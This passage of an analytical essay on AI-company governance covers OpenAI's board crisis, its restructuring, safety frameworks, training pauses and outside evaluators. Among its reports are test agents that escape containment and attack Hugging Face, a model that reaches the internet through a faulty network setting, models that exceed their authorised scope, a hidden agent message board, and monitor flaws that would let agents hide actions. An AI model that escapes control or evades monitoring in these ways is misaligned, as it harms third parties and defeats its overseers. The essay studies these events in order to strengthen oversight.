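The clearest test of whether the founders meant the Class F share to be temporary will come if their number approaches three. Letting the share lapse as planned would show that they did. Trying to admit new members to Founder LLC or lower the minimum number of founders would be entrenchment in the strict sense.

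## OpenAI's nonprofit control, from the founders' dispute to the restructuring

Unlike Anthropic's trustees so far, OpenAI's board has tested whether it could dismiss a chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and within five days it had agreed to take him back. The directors had a clear legal right to remove him, but nearly all the staff and OpenAI's biggest investor, Microsoft, took his side. OpenAI has since reorganised. A nonprofit foundation now appoints every director of the company, though most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

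### The founders' dispute of 2017

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. A few weeks earlier, Altman had emailed Elon Musk a plan for its bylaws, which would require the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it.

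The founders' emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to support its side of the case, although some of those emails are awkward for Altman too.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the company. He proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

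Musk's voting rule made that promise hard to rely on. Adding or removing a director would require all but one of the directors to agree. On a board of seven, six would have to agree to admit an eighth, including at least three of Musk's four appointees. If two of his appointees refused, he could keep his majority for as long as he liked. If directors could vote on their own removal, a director would need only one ally to stay. Musk may not have thought this through, since he wrote that he was "super tired". The rule would also have let any two of his co-founders block a newcomer.

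On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they replied that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him, and that he might keep it whatever his current intentions. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

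In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had not been able to trust Altman's judgment fully and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since the reasons he gave had changed. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money distract them from the question of control.

Musk had argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on course for AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Events in November 2023 supported Musk's view, when most employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and he returned as CEO within days.

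Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported two days later that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

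The emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, but weaker evidence of whose motives were better. Musk's court filing cites Brockman's private diary from November 2017 to claim that his co-founders secretly had other plans. OpenAI disputes this reading in *The truth Elon left out*. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* argues that OpenAI's leaders have a strong case on the danger of one person taking total control.

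In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it, an unusually strong formal power for a board to have over its investors.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. The board answered to no shareholders, so any four directors could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had agreed at the start of the year to invest $10 billion but had no seat on the board.

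On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

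On Saturday, investors and executives pressed the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from wrongdoing or the company's safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

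On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. The old board won two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

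### What the directors knew

Sutskever explained his part in Altman's removal in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He had considered the removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

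The directors therefore had a written case, but much of it was second-hand. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Three days after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever and Murati were both asking for him to return.

In 2024, Toner gave another reason for the board's distrust, saying that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, other former directors testified that Altman had misled them, as Catherina Gioino reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). These accounts come from people who lost the conflict with Altman, but they agree on the main complaint, that the board was supposed to supervise him and could not rely on what he told it.

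The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation for the new board. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI announced these findings in March 2024, and Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why a valid legal power failed

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. No rule required them to give way on 21 November, but if they had refused, they would have kept legal control of a company that had almost no staff and relied on Microsoft for computing power. Sutskever testified that Toner thought even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but the other directors were evidently unwilling to risk it.

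*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, connects this to what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to raise its profits by, for example, polluting more. Small shareholders may dislike pollution, but each knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so they accept the offer. Directors foresee this and increase pollution themselves to deter bidders.

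OpenAI had protected itself against that danger by giving investors no votes. The Harvard chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and employees with large stakes in the company's future profits. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. Employees and an investor together reversed the board's decision, though the employees had no seat on the board and the investor had no vote. Money was surely not the employees' only motive for signing the letter, since some admired Altman and others may have signed because their colleagues had.

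Microsoft's offer mattered so much because it made leaving OpenAI safe for employees. Unlike the challenger in selectorate theory, Microsoft could promise everyone a place, and it was rich enough for them to believe the promise.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had not prepared Microsoft, they went through two interim chief executives in three days, and they asked the staff to accept a serious accusation without evidence. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The episode shows that a board needs more than the legal right to dismiss a popular chief executive, but a board that had published detailed reasons and found a successor whom the researchers respected might have succeeded.

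### The restructuring of October 2025

Investors disliked the capped returns. Under the old structure, profits above 100 times an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made part of its $40 billion investment of April 2025 conditional on OpenAI changing this structure.

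OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

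The restructuring removed the caps on profit. The Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and will receive more if the company's valuation passes an undisclosed threshold. Microsoft's stake fell from 32% to about 27%, worth about $135 billion according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Employees and other investors held about 47%, which leaves roughly 26% for the Foundation.

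The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. In *Our structure*, OpenAI states that the Foundation alone holds special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors, and can replace them at any time. New share sales can reduce the Foundation's part of the profits without affecting those rights. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain notes in *November update* that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive, so others could remove a director who still had the Foundation's confidence.

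The attorneys general of two states obtained conditions on the restructuring. California's Rob Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and the priority of safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The agreements with the two states preserved the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors and kept the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation, with power to stop a model's release.

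Directors making safety decisions for the company must not consider stockholders' financial interests at all, as the coalition Not For Private Gain explains in *Sept 2026 update* (2026). This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation. The coalition calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, but says the nonprofit kept this responsibility.

These legal powers are substantial, but the old board did not fail in 2023 for lack of legal powers. Microsoft still has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, so it could again offer jobs to departing staff and let them keep working with much of the same technology. The agreements with the attorneys general would not stop employees from threatening to leave again.

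### Nine people on two boards

Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. California's agreement keeps Kolter off the company's board. Christiano attends its meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

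Replacing the company's directors would take the votes of six of the Foundation's 11 directors. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of those nine to vote to remove their colleagues or themselves. The Foundation would need ten directors who sit only on its own board to outnumber the nine, and California required it to add one such director within a year.

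*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. The nine directors who sit on both boards must put the charitable mission first when acting for the nonprofit, but must also weigh investors' returns when acting for the company. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, after an uproar over safety at OpenAI. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had put two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards.

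Some directors also have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. Documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. In the September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever had worried that Musk would buy Cerebras through Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

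Taylor defended the structure for OpenAI in 2025, writing that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds and that the nonprofit will spend the money on philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion programme. In its statement on the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation, OpenAI also promised that the mission would always guide safety decisions. A defender could add that directors who sit on both boards know the company well, whereas outsiders have to rely on what executives choose to report, as the directors did in 2023.

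The argument about money also counts against OpenAI. At the October 2025 valuation, a safety delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation $13 billion. Because the Foundation's grants depend on the company's success, it has a charitable reason to avoid such a delay as well as one to insist on it. Directors who sit on both boards may understand the company better but be less willing to stop it. The safety committee looks like a more promising check than the full board, because Kolter chairs it and Christiano is a member.

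### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about nearly the opposite. In a 2026 paper, which Gioino describes, they compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

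In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will hurt both investors and the mission. They think OpenAI's board hurt both in 2023. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, he kept his job, and safety-minded researchers later left. Fried argues that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He expects them to do nothing drastic soon, partly because Altman chose them, but thinks a structure has to work for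 decades and under less friendly successors. He prefers an arrangement like Anthropic's trust, provided investors can abolish it.

The two criticisms are more compatible than they first appear. Fried and Reiter discuss what the directors may legally do, while the *Report Card* discusses what these particular directors are likely to do. Both criticisms can apply to a board that has nearly unlimited powers but very little wish to use them.

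But "unconstrained" hardly describes directors whose main decision lasted less than a week. Another similarity between the two cases is that the guardians had a legal veto and a stronger party found a way around it. Unilever could override its directors and sell the business, and Microsoft could hire the staff. On this reading, giving investors a formal right to abolish the guardians would add a second constraint to an already severe one.

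The claim that the dismissal harmed safety is also hard to prove. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not dismissed Altman, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier. The paper compares only three companies, including Anthropic, so it is better at describing how such arrangements can fail than at estimating how often they do.

### Musk's lawsuit and California's

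Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He sought the company's return to its nonprofit structure and as much as $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

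Musk called the outcome a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). By late July, his company xAI had an appeal there, but it concerned a separate trade secrets claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). The verdict left the restructuring in place without deciding whether it was right. The lawsuit informed outsiders more than it restrained OpenAI, because it made public the founders' emails, Sutskever's deposition and the list of Altman's investments.

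Unlike Musk, the attorneys general do not have to show that they were personally wronged and sued in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, a little over a year after he agreed to the restructuring. He blamed the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

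According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's suit names both the Foundation and the company and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the attack and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so a victory for California would not necessarily change who appoints OpenAI's directors. But Bonta does not own OpenAI shares and, unlike most of the current directors, does not owe his position to Altman. Unlike the directors in 2023, he also does not face the threat of his staff leaving for Microsoft.

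### The delayed public listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 but has not gone ahead. Altman told Allie Garfinkle, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". He said the company had work to do on safety first, according to the Financial Express article *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

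Money may have mattered as well. Months earlier, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* had relayed a report that he refused to list at a lower valuation and that advisers were worried about the market. Both reasons could be true, since a company that has to justify holding back a model to new shareholders has less freedom than a private one, and Altman also had an obvious interest in waiting for a better price.

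By early December, OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and it still hoped to go public in 2027. But its annualised revenue of $50 billion in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. It has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, so it will probably have to keep raising money.

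Public shareholders would not gain the right to appoint directors under the present structure, but investors could refuse to buy shares, or pay less for them, because the directors may ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Investors without control can still help to change the rules, as SoftBank did with its conditions in 2025. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general and asked them to relax the agreement for the sake of a listing. OpenAI would have to persuade both attorneys general, one of whom is now suing it.

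## Safety rules, committees and outside auditors

Directors and trustees can dismiss an AI company's leaders, but they seldom decide whether a particular training run goes ahead. The company's own safety rules usually govern that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names dangerous capabilities and lists the protections a model needs before the company may use or release it.

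How much safety rules restrain leaders depends on who can change the rules, who finds out about breaches, and who can stop the work. The rules don't bind a chief executive who can rewrite them, keep breaches private and overrule anyone who objects.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

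Staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. He also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive, whom the rules most need to restrain, can also change them. The board can reverse his decisions.

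An exception in the rules lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival and announce the change publicly. Outsiders can easily check only the public announcement.

Any employee can report a suspected breach. OpenAI promises to investigate and take corrective action, but it does not promise to publish its findings. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

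The strongest internal check is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its questions had delayed other models too. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, adds that he met no pushback. This is good evidence that people outside management have slowed OpenAI's releases, but nobody yet knows what would happen if Altman refused to delay one. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the coalition found no public sign that they had their own staff.

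OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026 it classed its new model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks without having done so, and by then it had already restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance. In OpenAI's defence, the Critical rule requires it to specify safeguards but does not say where, and the company had listed several, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, though nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether these were enough.

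### Anthropic's dropped pledge and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

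Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise say that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work without making the world safer.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it became hard to keep. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's judgment of its rivals. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so the policy constrains Anthropic least when competition is fiercest. The news site Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work within seven months, so the headline was too pessimistic about what companies would do, but Anthropic had still given up an obligation.

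Under the version of the policy before the rewrite, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation gave the trustees no veto. If the same procedure still applies, the trustees could now block a change through the directors they elect, who form a majority of the board.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a danger threshold. The September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That closes a gap in coverage, but the reviewers still work within a company whose board Larry Page and Sergey Brin can elect.

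### When the companies stopped work

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

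Another halt followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

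Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. It also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

In all these cases the company stopped its own work. OpenAI's framework gives such decisions to Altman or his delegate. The company's account of its practices, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), adds only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

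The committee could have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even if Altman had wanted to go ahead. Its power to stop a training run is less clear, because by September OpenAI had not published how it interprets the committee's authority over "safety and security". Anthropic's directors could have stopped either a release or a training run at their company. No outside evaluator could have done so at either company, and a state attorney general would have needed to persuade a court.

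The pauses are therefore good evidence that leaders will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. OpenAI says its halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. But the pauses give little evidence that anyone could restrain a leader who wanted to continue. After the Hugging Face attack, the leaders also had selfish reasons to stop, since another attack could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers.

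The weeks before the attack were a harder test, because nobody yet felt pressure to stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

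OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. That addresses technical control, but the main problem in June was that people who saw the warning did not think they needed to stop. Mandatory safety documentation could help with this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that every frontier run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should need structured safety documentation before it continues.

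Stopping a release can also increase the power of insiders. OpenAI reviews internal and external deployment separately, so a model that fails the review for public release might still pass the review for staff use. The company would then have a more capable system than anyone outside could use. A pause in training does not create this gap, because nobody gets the better model.

### Embedded evaluators

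On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch training, read internal documents and question staff, while those who test a finished model from outside see only how it behaves.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page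 report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently tell readers that it had.

After the September pledges, the main dispute was still over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information.

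Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

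OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

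These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

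Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so outsiders are still unlikely to discover a breach of the Preparedness Framework unless OpenAI discloses it. Reporting has improved since the summer pilot, because Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

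Better access would not make the results conclusive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to use an evaluation to learn much about how a model behaves outside the tested setting. Evaluators who can only warn also depend on someone with authority believing them.

### The White House accord and the law

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

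A vague promise can also make it easier for a company to back away from a precise one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly meet those commitments, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-level access.

By 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that they left open who would enforce the limits. They also want to base the limits partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own figures for this measure, but outsiders cannot verify them.

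Laws can reach companies that refuse to volunteer. Kwon and Casper compared how the main ones treated internal deployment as of January 2026.

| Law | When it covers internal use | Regular reporting | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When a company uses a model "extensively" | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Report within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same, but only within New York | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Report within 72 hours |
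| EU AI Act and its code of practice | When a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless it is solely for scientific research | Detailed report when a model goes on the market; for internal systems, mainly a general safety framework | Report at any stage of a model's life |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. It requires developers to register, so the state will at least know which companies to question. In the EU, a company must reassess a model whose capabilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material. This rule is weak for internal systems because staff can retrain them and connect them to other systems without announcing a new version.

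If OpenAI had written one of these quarterly summaries at the end of June 2026, it could hardly have explained the agents' hidden message board, because its staff did not yet understand what they had found. An inspector with direct access might have noticed it sooner. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it arrives.

Under SB 53, a company can also face penalties for breaking its own published framework. That gives written rules some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

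Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version. The document leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level, applies largely to models released outside the company, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI could therefore break its strictest promises without breaching the framework that California can enforce.

Older laws may fill part of this gap. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the company's public statements about safety misled people and so violated the state's unfair competition law. If the claim succeeds, a voluntary promise could create legal risk even when it doesn't appear in a compliance document.

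In its suit against OpenAI, California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be only $200,000 per defendant, although it might count violations differently. The state has also asked a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This request matters far more than the penalties because it is one of the few ways an outsider could compel the company to change its internal testing.

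### Misuse by leaders

Nearly all these checks are designed to catch accidents, rogue AI systems or malicious outsiders. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chief executive who used an internal system to identify critics among the staff, or to plan a campaign against hostile directors, would not cause harm on that scale.

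The framework requires safeguards for Critical models to withstand malicious insiders. These safeguards could catch an engineer who steals a model, but they are less likely to catch a chief executive, because he has the final say on which safeguards are good enough.

The embedded evaluators could also miss misuse by a company's leaders. Apollo will check whether models work against their developers' intentions, but a model that secretly carries out the chief executive's orders may be doing what its developer intends. Goodfire might find a hidden loyalty by chance while studying models' inner workings. SB 53 focuses on the loss of human control over AI, which is a different problem from a few leaders having too much control over it.

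Some proposed disclosures would help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the concentration of power inside laboratories as one reason for greater openness. It proposes that companies report roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior those employees are, which uses are forbidden, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. More sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted third parties.

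Suppose a company reported that 2,000 employees could use its best model in March, but only 12 executives could in September. Outsiders would see exclusive access developing, even without knowing what the executives were doing with the model. The explanation might be innocent, such as a security scare, but a regulator would know to ask for it.

Headcounts would not show what leaders tell AI systems to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record every consequential decision before acting on it, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. The record would name the person who decided and preserve any objections. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would see a summary.

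This comes closer to a check on leaders than anything the companies have adopted, because the record would include the chief executive's own orders. The chief executive could still leave an order out, so the supervisor would also need system activity logs that the chief executive could not edit. The supervisor would also have to be someone the company could not choose or dismiss.

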